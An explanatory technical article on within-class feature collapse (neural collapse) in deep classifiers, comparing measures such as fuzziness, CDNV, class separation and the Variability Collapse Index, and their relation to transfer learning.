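# Within-class feature collapse in deep classifiers: causes, measurement and effects on transfer and segmentation

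## What is within-class collapse?

Within-class collapse is the tendency of neural network classifiers to represent all examples of a class by nearly the same internal vector. For example, a network trained on photographs labelled "dog", "cat" and "bird" must learn to tell a husky from a cat, but no label distinguishes a husky from a poodle. The features it learns vary little from one dog to the next, so they separate dogs from cats well but don't meaningfully separate bulldogs, huskies and poodles. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* to explain why such a network can do badly at a later task. Someone who submits a picture of a husky to a visual search engine usually expects huskies back, not just any dogs.

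Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a network assigns a probability to every breed, and its probability for "dog" is the sum over the dog breeds. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and for a photograph of a husky it splits in two:

$$-\log p(\text{husky}) = -\log p(\text{dog}) - \log p(\text{husky}\mid\text{dog}).$$

Training on breed labels reduces both terms, while training on the label "dog" reduces only $-\log p(\text{dog})$. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) derives this split for any number of fine classes grouped into two coarse ones. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) gives the matching result for gradients, the signals that adjust the network during training. All fine classes under the correct coarse label receive the same gradient, so the coarse loss separates dogs from cats but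 not huskies from poodles.

The lack of a term separating the breeds does not by itself imply collapse, since the loss could leave them as far apart as they were at the start. Experiments show that the members of a class do draw together, and the standard reference for this finding is *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020).

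### The parts of a classifier

A deep classifier consists of an encoder and a final linear layer. The encoder is all the layers before the last, and it maps an input $x$ to a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers. These numbers are the penultimate features, which many papers call last-layer features or activations. The linear layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and it gives class $c$ the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

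During training, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle w_y, h(x)\rangle + b_y)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp(\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c)}.$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the linear layer together to reduce the average of this loss. Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly one, so the loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training example correctly. Raising the correct score further above the others always lowers the loss, so training can keep changing the features long after the last training error is gone.

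People often reuse an encoder trained on one task, the source task, for another, the downstream task. Two common ways to adapt it are linear probing and fine-tuning. A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits only a new linear classifier to its features. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), this is usually again a softmax classifier with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the downstream task. A probe can use only the variation that remains in the frozen features, whereas fine-tuning can in principle restore distinctions that the source task left out. Within-class collapse can harm transfer, but does not always.

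### Splitting the spread of the features

To say how far a class has collapsed, one has to separate two kinds of spread. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of the $i$-th example of class $c$, with equally many examples in every class. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of the features in class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all examples. Three covariance matrices then describe the spread:

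$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$\Sigma_B = \operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

$$\Sigma_T = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_G)(h_{i,c}-\mu_G)^\top$$

The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ describes how examples scatter around their own class mean, the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ how the class means scatter around the global mean, and the total covariance $\Sigma_T$ how all examples scatter when one ignores the labels. They satisfy

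$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B.$$

This follows from writing each deviation from the global mean as $h_{i,c}-\mu_G = (h_{i,c}-\mu_c) + (\mu_c-\mu_G)$ and multiplying out. The result has two terms that average to $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$, plus cross terms that each contain $h_{i,c}-\mu_c$ only once. Within a class, $\mu_c-\mu_G$ is constant and the deviations $h_{i,c}-\mu_c$ average to zero by the definition of the class mean, so the cross terms also average to zero.

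If two dogs have the one-dimensional features 1 and 3, and two cats have 7 and 9, then the class means are 2 and 8 and the global mean is 5. The within-class variance is 1, the between-class variance is 9, and the total variance is 10.

If one multiplies all four features by ten, each variance grows a hundredfold, although nothing about the arrangement has changed. A small $\Sigma_W$ alone therefore means little, and within-class collapse is the shrinking of $\Sigma_W$ relative to $\Sigma_B$. In the example the ratio is 1/9. For features with many dimensions, Papyan and colleagues use

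$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where tr, the trace, sums the diagonal entries of a matrix and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$, which stands in for an inverse that does not exist when the features have more dimensions than the class means span. Lower values mean more collapse. Later work often calls this quantity fuzziness, and several rival measures exist.

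Ronald Fisher compared the two spreads in his 1936 discriminant analysis, which looks for a projection of the data in which classes lie far apart relative to their internal spread. His method takes the measurements as given and, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, can only project them linearly. A deep network learns the features themselves, so its training can change $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ directly. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) starts from the same decomposition to define a similar collapse in networks that predict numerical targets rather than classes.

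Two other phenomena have confusingly similar names. Representation collapse is a failure of self-supervised learning (training without labels) in which the model maps all inputs to similar vectors, so the differences between classes disappear along with those within them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as the degradation of successive generative models that learn from their predecessors' output. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) contrast it with the collapse in classifiers, which they describe as structured and often beneficial.

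### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues found that the shrinking of within-class variation comes together with a striking regularity in the positions of the class means and in the final layer. They named the whole pattern neural collapse and described it by four properties, towards which a network moves as training proceeds:

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class converge to their class mean, so $\Sigma_W \to 0$. This is within-class collapse.
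- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): measured from the global mean, the class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the largest that is possible for all pairs at once.
- NC3, self-duality: the weight vectors of the linear layer line up with the class means, up to a common rescaling.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class whose training mean lies closest to the features.

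The number of classes, $C$, determines the angle between class means in a simplex ETF. If $C$ unit vectors have pairwise cosines all equal to $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\rho$. This cannot be negative, so $\rho \ge -1/(C-1)$, and a simplex ETF attains this bound. Two class means therefore point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle (120 degrees apart), and four form a regular tetrahedron (about 109.5 degrees apart). With 1,000 classes, the angle is barely more than 90 degrees. Every pair of classes is equally far apart, which is strange given that some classes have much more similar inputs than others. In the end state, a husky class would be exactly as far from a poodle class as from a class of lorries.

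Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 when the linear layer is the best one for the given features. For a squared-error loss, the optimal weights depend on the class means and on $\Sigma_T$. Once $\Sigma_W$ is zero, the covariance decomposition reduces $\Sigma_T$ to $\Sigma_B$, which depends on the class means alone. The symmetry of the simplex ETF then makes the weights proportional to the class means, which is NC3. Because these means have equal length, the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4. A second proof covers cross-entropy, assuming that training finds the linear classifier with the largest margin between classes.

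Real networks only approach this end state, so each property needs a measure of how close a network is to it. Kothapalli's (2022) review of the theory, *Neural Collapse*, uses one measure for each property and counts a network as collapsed when all four tend to zero. The measure for NC1 is the fuzziness ratio given above, and the measure for NC4 is the share of examples on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree.

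### The original experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifiers, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven standard datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet. They gave every class in a dataset the same number of training images, reducing ImageNet to 600 per class, and used no data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and similar changes to the images). For each architecture, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on every other dataset, training 480 models in all. For each of the 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch (pass through the training data).

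The important choice was the length of training, 300 epochs for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets. This took the networks well into what the paper calls the terminal phase of training, which begins when the training error first reaches zero. Because wrong labels in several of the datasets can prevent a perfect score, the paper counts the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet.

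They then passed the training images through saved snapshots of each network and computed the means and covariances of the penultimate features. Fuzziness fell during training and kept falling well after the terminal phase began. The lengths of the class means became more equal, the cosines between them moved towards $-1/(C-1)$, and the linear layer's weights approached the class means. On test images, the network's predictions increasingly matched those of the nearest-mean rule.

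All the datasets showed this trend, but their final fuzziness values differed widely. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), which re-examines the published curves, fuzziness ended on the order of $10^{-4}$ on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and above 1 on the reduced ImageNet. A value above 1 means, roughly, that in the directions along which the class means differ, the variance within classes is on average still larger than the variance between them, which is hard to call a collapse. The experiments show that within-class variation shrinks relative to between-class variation under long training without augmentation, but not that it becomes negligible on every dataset.

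The paper also links the pattern to better performance. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR100 (from 77.19% to 76.56%) and, on ImageNet, for ResNet (from 65.41% to 64.45%) and DenseNet (from 65.04% to 62.38%). Resistance to adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image designed to flip the prediction) also improved. Collapse and better performance occurred over the same stretch of training, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Each model was also chosen by its test error in the last epoch, which somewhat favours that epoch in the accuracy comparison. The accuracies cover only the classes the networks were trained on, so they don't show whether a network that learned "dog" can still tell breeds apart.

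If $\Sigma_W$ were exactly zero, the encoder would map every example of a class to the same feature vector, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* concludes that information useful for image segmentation, completion or generation is "severely lost". In trained networks $\Sigma_W$ is not exactly zero, and variation that is tiny compared with the distance between classes can still be enough to tell finer classes apart. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) examines networks trained on coarser versions of the CIFAR-10 labels, whose features had apparently collapsed. It reconstructs the original ten classes from the remaining variation with 93% accuracy on the test set, nearly what the same architecture achieves when trained on the true labels.

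## How is within-class variation measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Whether a network counts as collapsed depends on the measure. Researchers use at least seven, and for the same features, one can indicate complete collapse while another indicates plenty of spread. A change to the training recipe can also increase collapse by one measure and reduce it by another. Most of this disagreement has a simple geometric cause that an example with four points in a plane can show.

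### Two toy examples

Suppose that the features have two dimensions and that classes A and B have two examples each. Consider two arrangements:

- Sideways spread: A has the features (2, 1) and (2, −1), and B has (−2, 1) and (−2, −1).
- Lengthwise spread: A has (3, 0) and (1, 0), and B has (−3, 0) and (−1, 0).

In both arrangements the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and every example lies exactly one unit from its class mean. Sideways spread is at right angles to the line between the class means, so it makes no difference to telling A from B. Lengthwise spread is along that line and brings one example of each class closer to the other class. The between-class covariance is the same in both cases, and only the within-class covariance differs:

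$$\Sigma_B=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W^{\text{sideways}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W^{\text{lengthwise}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

### Measures of total spread

The most direct comparison divides the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance. With $n$ examples in each class, this squared-distance ratio is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}=\frac{\sum_{c,i}\lVert h_{i,c}-\mu_c\rVert^2}{n\sum_c\lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2}.$$

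This measure ranges from zero upwards, and lower values mean more collapse. It equals 0.25 in both toy examples because a trace adds up the variance in all directions, wherever the class means lie.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, compare classes pair by pair instead. Their class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) for classes $i$ and $j$ is

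$$V_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i+\operatorname{Var}_j}{2\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the average squared distance of class $i$'s features from their mean. For a whole dataset one averages $V_{ij}$ over all pairs. Both toy examples give $(1+1)/(2\cdot 16)=0.0625$. With two equally large classes, the CDNV is always a quarter of the squared-distance ratio. With many classes arranged as a simplex ETF it is about half.

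The two measures can diverge when some classes lie much closer together than others. The CDNV is an average of ratios, so a few pairs with nearby means, such as two similar dog breeds, can dominate it. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which treats the tokens of a language model as classes, gives such pairs even more weight by dividing by the squared distance between the means a second time. That suits a setting with many easily confused classes of unequal size, but it makes the result depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by ten reduces it to a hundredth of its value.

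### Measures of spread along the class means

Fuzziness, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, weights the within-class variance by direction. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. In the toy examples it is 1/4 horizontally and 0 vertically, so fuzziness is 0 for sideways (vertical) spread and 0.25 for lengthwise (horizontal) spread. Galanti and colleagues call their definition, the CDNV, "essentially the same" as that of Papyan and colleagues and chose it because it simplifies the theory. But the two measures disagree for sideways spread, where fuzziness is at its minimum and the CDNV is not.

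Papyan and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, as does *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026), which would halve the toy values. Others leave out this division, which makes their values 1,000 times larger on ImageNet. The name NC1 doesn't reliably identify the measure either, because *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) both use it for the squared-distance ratio. One paper could therefore correctly report an "NC1" of 0 and another an "NC1" of 0.25 for the same sideways spread.

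A newer measure does for the CDNV what fuzziness does for the squared-distance ratio. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines a directional CDNV, which counts only the variance along the line between two class means. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, write it as

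$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u_{ij}^\top\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{\lVert\mu_j-\mu_i\rVert^2},\qquad u_{ij}=\frac{\mu_j-\mu_i}{\lVert\mu_j-\mu_i\rVert},$$

with $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of class $i$. It is 0 for sideways spread and 0.0625 for lengthwise spread. (Their version of the ordinary CDNV lacks the 2 in the denominator, so its values are twice those of Galanti and colleagues.)

The directional CDNV gives an upper bound on classification error. Suppose a classifier assigns each example to the nearer of two known class means, which are a distance $d$ apart. It misclassifies an example of class $i$ only if the example lies at least $d/2$ from its own mean in the direction of the other mean. If $v$ is the directional CDNV, the variance of class $i$ along the line between the means is $d^2v$. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, then shows that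 the error is at most $4v/(1+4v)$, and therefore at most $4v$.

Luthra and colleagues show that no constant smaller than 4 works if one knows only the variance. When the classifier has to estimate the means from a few examples, the error has further terms that do depend on the total spread.

The directional and ordinary CDNV differ greatly in self-supervised training. Luthra and colleagues trained encoders with four self-supervised methods (MAE, SimCLR, DINO-v2 and VICReg) for 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The directional CDNV of the encoders' features fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and for some methods rose for a time. So even without labels, the features collapsed substantially along the lines between class means, but barely at all when measured by total spread.

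Variation away from the lines between class means doesn't affect how well those classes can be separated, but it can matter for other classes. Luthra and colleagues describe a model in which several independent properties of an image each have their own direction. Suppose there are four properties (colour, background, shape and size), each with two values, equal gaps between the values and no other variation. For telling shapes apart, the directional CDNV is zero, but the CDNV as Galanti and colleagues define it is 0.75, because colour, background and size all count as within-class variation. The same holds for each of the other three tasks. The directional CDNV, if computed only on the source classes, would therefore show complete collapse even though the features keep everything the other tasks need.

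### Class separation and the length of features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, devised a measure based on angles in order to compare networks trained with different losses. The cosine distance between two feature vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Class separation is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

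where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between examples of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all examples. Here higher values mean more collapse, and the range is 0 to 1. If one first rescales every feature vector to length one and the classes are balanced, $1-R^2$ is the share of the total variance that lies within classes. An $R^2$ of 0.35 thus means that 65% of the variance of the rescaled features is within-class variation.

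For lengthwise spread, $R^2$ is 1, its maximum, because (3, 0) and (1, 0) point the same way and differ only in length. For sideways spread, (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6, so their distance is 0.4. The averages include each example's zero distance from itself, so $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is 0.2. The average distance between the classes is 1.8, so $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is 1 and $R^2$ is 0.8. Class separation and fuzziness therefore rank the two arrangements in opposite orders.

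$R^2$ also depends on where the origin is, unlike the covariance measures. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every point in the lengthwise example makes all four vectors point in the same direction, so every cosine distance is zero and $R^2$ becomes 0/0. This matters in practice because the penultimate features of many networks are averages of non-negative activations, so their global mean lies well away from zero.

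### The Variability Collapse Index

Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, derive their measure from the loss of a linear probe. Suppose one fits a linear regression from the features to the labels, where the target $e_c$ for class $c$ is a vector with a 1 in position $c$ and 0 elsewhere:

$$L(W,b)=\frac{1}{2Cn}\sum_{c,i}\lVert Wh_{i,c}+b-e_c\rVert^2.$$

This loss is quadratic, so setting its derivatives to zero gives the best weights, $W=\frac1C\sum_c e_c(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top\Sigma_T^\dagger$. Substituting them back leaves

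$$\min_{W,b}L=\frac{C-1}{2C}-\frac{1}{2C}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B\right).$$

The first term is the loss of a predictor that ignores the features and outputs $1/C$ for every class. The trace records how much the features improve on it. It can be at most the rank of $\Sigma_B$ (the number of dimensions that the class means span), and it reaches that limit when the features have fully collapsed. Xu and Liu therefore define the Variability Collapse Index as

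$$\text{VCI}=1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B)}{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_B)}.$$

The VCI runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more collapse. When the rank is $C-1$, the VCI is the share of the variance in the labels that a linear fit cannot explain, which equals the best regression loss divided by the loss of the constant predictor. Sideways spread gives a VCI of 0 because the horizontal coordinate predicts the label perfectly. With lengthwise spread, $\Sigma_T$ is 5 in the horizontal direction, so the trace is 4/5 and the VCI is 0.2.

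The VCI and fuzziness agree that sideways spread does not count, but they weight the remaining spread differently. Suppose that along direction $j$ the class means have variance $b_j$ and the examples vary around them with variance $w_j$, with no correlation between directions. Then, for $r$ directions,

$$\text{fuzziness}=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{w_j}{b_j},\qquad \text{VCI}=\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{w_j}{b_j+w_j}.$$

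A direction in which the class means barely differ has a very small $b_j$, which can make fuzziness very large, but the direction contributes at most $1/r$ to the VCI.

Fuzziness and the VCI also differ when feature directions are correlated. Xu and Liu take features with $\Sigma_B=\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ and $\Sigma_W$ equal to the identity, and add the second coordinate to the first. Fuzziness doubles from 1 to 2, but the VCI remains 0.5 because a linear probe can undo the change by subtracting the second coordinate. More generally, invertible linear transformations of the features never change the VCI, whereas fuzziness is guaranteed to stay the same only under those that act separately inside and outside the span of the class means.

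Xu and Liu argue that a measure meant to predict probe accuracy should have this invariance, since the best probe loss has it too. But the best loss is invariant only for probes without a penalty on large weights. A penalised probe needs large weights to use a direction in which the features vary little, so shrinking the features along that direction makes it harder to use. The derivation also covers only the loss on the source labels, so it gives no guarantee about the loss on a downstream task.

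### The dimensions that remain

A different approach is to count the directions in which members of a class still vary. *Neural Collapse by Design*, a 2026 paper on classification losses for normalised features, uses the effective rank of each class's features, averaged over classes, as its measure of NC1. In its usual definition, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k},$$

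where the $s_j$ are the singular values of the matrix of features. A close relative is the participation ratio, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, with $\lambda_j$ the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) computes it for each class. If a class varies equally in $D$ directions and not at all in the others, both quantities equal $D$.

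The effective rank of the deviations from the class mean depends on the shape of the spread but not on its size. It stays the same even if every example moves a thousand times closer to the mean. Effective rank measures collapse only if one does not subtract the class mean, because the feature matrix then approaches rank one as the examples approach their mean. In the toy examples, the centred version gives 1 for both arrangements. The uncentred version gives about 1.89 for sideways spread and 1 for lengthwise spread, which puts them in the same order as class separation does.

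Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, use the within-class variance after dividing all features by the length of the longest possible feature vector. This removes the effect of scale but does not compare the variance with the distance between classes. An advantage of this measure is that it bounds information. If one adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate of the rescaled features, the noisy features carry information about the input beyond its label of at most the within-class variance divided by $2\sigma^2$. With little noise, this bound can be high even when the variance is very small, which fits Yang and colleagues' recovery of ten classes from apparently collapsed features.

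The table lists the properties of the measures. In it, fuzziness is not divided by the number of classes, and the CDNV has a factor of 2 in its denominator.

| Measure | Range | More collapse | Sideways | Lengthwise | Transformations that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-distance ratio | 0 upwards | lower | 0.25 | 0.25 | shift, rotation, common rescaling |
| CDNV | 0 upwards | lower | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | shift, rotation, common rescaling |
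| Fuzziness | 0 upwards | lower | 0 | 0.25 | shift, linear maps acting separately inside and outside the span of the class means |
| Directional CDNV | 0 upwards | lower | 0 | 0.0625 | shift, rotation, common rescaling |
| Class separation $R^2$ | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.8 | 1 | rotation, rescaling of each vector separately |
| VCI | 0 to 1 | lower | 0 | 0.2 | shift, every invertible linear map |
| Effective rank, centred | 1 upwards | (shape only) | 1 | 1 | shift, rotation, common rescaling |

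### The measures in trained networks

Trained networks have a great deal of sideways spread, which is within-class variance outside the span of the class means. Xu and Liu trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and measured the within-class variance of its penultimate features inside and outside that span. The variance inside fell steadily while the variance outside kept growing. They also prove that the training loss permits this, because the final layer can give zero weight to directions outside the span.

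The room for such growth depends on the number of feature dimensions and classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 penultimate features, but its ten class means span at most nine dimensions. Fuzziness and the VCI fell during its training, while the squared-distance ratio and the average within-class cosine measure showed no consistent trend across three training schedules. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose class means can span 999 of 2,048 dimensions, all four measures indicated increasing collapse. Xu and Liu also trained two small vision transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, on ImageNet. These have only 192 and 384 features for 1,000 classes, so no variation lies outside the span of the class means, and the four measures agreed even more clearly. If one paper reports no collapse on CIFAR-10 and another reports strong collapse on ImageNet, the difference may therefore come only from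 how much of the feature space their measures cover.

The ResNet-50 also shows why fuzziness is hard to compute reliably. The means of 1,000 classes differ in at most 999 directions, and the 999th eigenvalue of $\Sigma_B$ was only about 0.002. A within-class variance of 0.02 in that direction would add 10 to the trace. Rounding errors also turn zero eigenvalues into small nonzero ones, so the software needs a rule for which to discard. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_T$ are larger and more even, so the VCI avoids most of this problem.

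Xu and Liu then tested which measure tracks transfer by training two groups of ResNet-50s on ImageNet. In the first group they varied the softmax temperature $\tau$, the number by which the network divides its class scores before converting them to probabilities. In the second they added a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the cosine similarity between features of the same class, which pushes those features apart in angle. They measured collapse on 50,000 ImageNet training images and fitted linear probes on ten downstream datasets, including pets, flowers, aircraft and cars. Their transfer score is the average log odds of the downstream accuracies ($\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for accuracy $p$) minus the log odds of the network's ImageNet accuracy.

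The table gives the two ends of each group.

| Training setting | Fuzziness | Squared-distance ratio | Within-class cosine similarity | VCI | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.1$ | 15.93 | 2.83 | 0.463 | 0.796 | 75.4% | 0.325 |
| $\tau=1.0$ | 11.46 | 1.63 | 0.577 | 0.720 | 77.9% | 0.116 |
| $\lambda=2.5$ | 13.15 | 2.78 | 0.410 | 0.722 | 77.5% | 0.044 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 13.92 | 9.96 | 0.172 | 0.665 | 77.7% | −0.238 |

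(The paper defines the cosine measure as a distance, but the values fall as the penalty on similarity grows, so they must be similarities, for which higher means more collapse.)

As the temperature rises, all four measures indicate more collapse and the transfer score falls. With the cosine penalty, the measures disagree. The squared-distance ratio more than triples and the cosine similarity drops by more than half, both indicating much less collapse, yet transfer gets worse. Only the VCI, which falls, indicates more collapse, so its relation to transfer is the same in both groups.

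The likely reason, as in the toy examples, is that a network can satisfy the penalty by spreading the members of a class sideways, where the spread does not hurt classification. This added variation was evidently of little use to the downstream tasks. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, probe accuracy fell from 55.1% at $\lambda=2.5$ to 43.6% at $\lambda=10$. A method can therefore increase within-class variation, as measured by a higher squared-distance ratio or a lower cosine similarity, without improving the features.

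The VCI has a perfect record in two groups, but this evidence is limited because the groups contain only six and five networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. In the temperature group, two thirds of the fall in the transfer score comes from subtracting the rising ImageNet accuracy, and the average downstream log odds fell only from 1.445 to 1.375. In the penalty group, fuzziness rose and then fell. Its correlation with the transfer score, calculated from the published values, is about −0.4, compared with 0.98 for the VCI. With only five networks, a correlation of −0.4 is too weak to count as a reversal.

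The VCI also does not determine how well a network transfers. The networks with $\tau=1$, $\lambda=2.5$ and $\lambda=3.75$ have almost the same VCI, between 0.719 and 0.722, but their accuracies on Stanford Cars are 60.1%, 55.1% and 50.4%. The VCI ordered networks well within one family of training runs, but networks from different families with nearly the same VCI differed in accuracy by up to almost ten percentage points.

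The published numbers could also mislead anyone comparing them with other work, because at least one fuzziness value doesn't match the stated definition. Xu and Liu define fuzziness without dividing by the number of classes. If $a$ is fuzziness divided by the number of directions, the VCI can be at most $a/(1+a)$, so a VCI of 0.72 over 999 directions requires a fuzziness of at least about 2,570. The published value for that network is 11.46, so the calculation must have either divided by the number of classes or left out many of the directions.

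### A measuring procedure

Measurements of within-class variation depend so much on the details of the method that they are useful to others only if those details are reported. The choices below suit penultimate features of image classifiers, and most carry over to other networks.

Neural collapse is defined on training examples, so testing for it requires the training set, whereas a claim about what the encoder does to new images requires held-out ones. In Xu and Liu's experiments, the VCI fell on both training and test images. Galanti and colleagues prove that a small CDNV on the training set implies a small one on new examples of the same classes, up to error terms that typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples per class. Sakamoto and Sato prove a comparable bound for their rescaled variance, with terms that depend on the network's weight matrices. These bounds give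 reason to expect similar values on the two sets, but it is still best to measure and report both.

Any measurement of within-class variation also has to specify which labels define the classes, because a low value from the same formula can be good or bad depending on the labels. Low variation within the source classes may mean that the encoder has discarded detail that a later task needs, whereas low variation within the downstream task's own classes helps that task, as the error bound of Luthra and colleagues shows.

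The natural default is to measure variation at the input to the final linear layer, after any pooling over image positions. Earlier convolutional layers produce a vector for each position in the image, and these vectors must be either averaged or, as Kornblith and colleagues do, joined into one long vector. The two options can give different values because averaging removes variation in where things appear. The description of a measurement should also include any later processing. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports its collapse measures separately for raw penultimate features and for two versions that discard some feature directions by projecting onto principal components.

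The images should go through the same fixed transform used at test time. Xu and Liu resize the shorter side of each ImageNet image to 256 pixels, crop the centre and normalise the colours. Random crops and flips would mix differences between views of one image with differences between members of a class. Dropout should be off for the same reason.

Too few examples make features look more collapsed than they are. With $n$ examples per class, the measured $\Sigma_W$ is too small by a factor of $1-1/n$, because each class mean is fitted to the same examples. The measured $\Sigma_B$ is too large by roughly $\Sigma_W/n$, because errors in the class means look like differences between classes. If the true squared-distance ratio is 4, five examples per class give about 1.8, and fifty give about 3.6. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removes the same noise from averages of a language model's internal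 states by computing the averages on two separate halves of the data and taking the covariance between the two sets. The errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average. The same method works for $\Sigma_B$.

The VCI requires the number of examples $N$ to be much larger than the number of features $p$, because a linear regression on pure noise still explains about $p/(N-1)$ of the variance in the labels when the features outnumber the classes. With 2,048 features, this error is a tolerable 4% for 50,000 images but 41% for 5,000. When the images don't outnumber the features, the regression normally fits perfectly and the VCI is zero whatever the state of the network. Keeping the error to 1% with 2,048 features requires about 205,000 images, or 205 for each ImageNet class.

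Counts of dimensions need many examples in every single class, since $n$ examples vary around their mean in at most $n-1$ directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that under mild regularity assumptions the estimated participation ratio $\hat\gamma$ follows

$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma,$$

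where $P$ is the number of inputs, $Q$ the number of recorded units and $\gamma$ the true value for unlimited numbers of both. If one records the whole layer and wants the dimensionality of that layer alone, only the error from $P$ matters. A class that truly varies in 100 dimensions then appears to have about 33 with 50 images and 93 with 1,300. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which leaves out the products in which the same input or unit occurs twice, since these cause the bias.

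Computing fuzziness requires deciding what to do with small eigenvalues of $\Sigma_B$. One option is to keep the largest $\min(p, C-1)$, the maximum number that can be nonzero, but this retains tiny ones such as the 0.002 in the ResNet-50. The other is to discard those below a threshold; *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* uses $10^{-3}$. The threshold should be relative to the largest eigenvalue, because otherwise multiplying all features by ten changes which directions are kept. Computing fuzziness at several thresholds shows whether the ranking of the networks depends on the choice. If it does, the VCI is the safer measure. The squared-distance ratio should be reported with either measure, because the gap between them shows how much of the spread is in directions that don't separate the class means.

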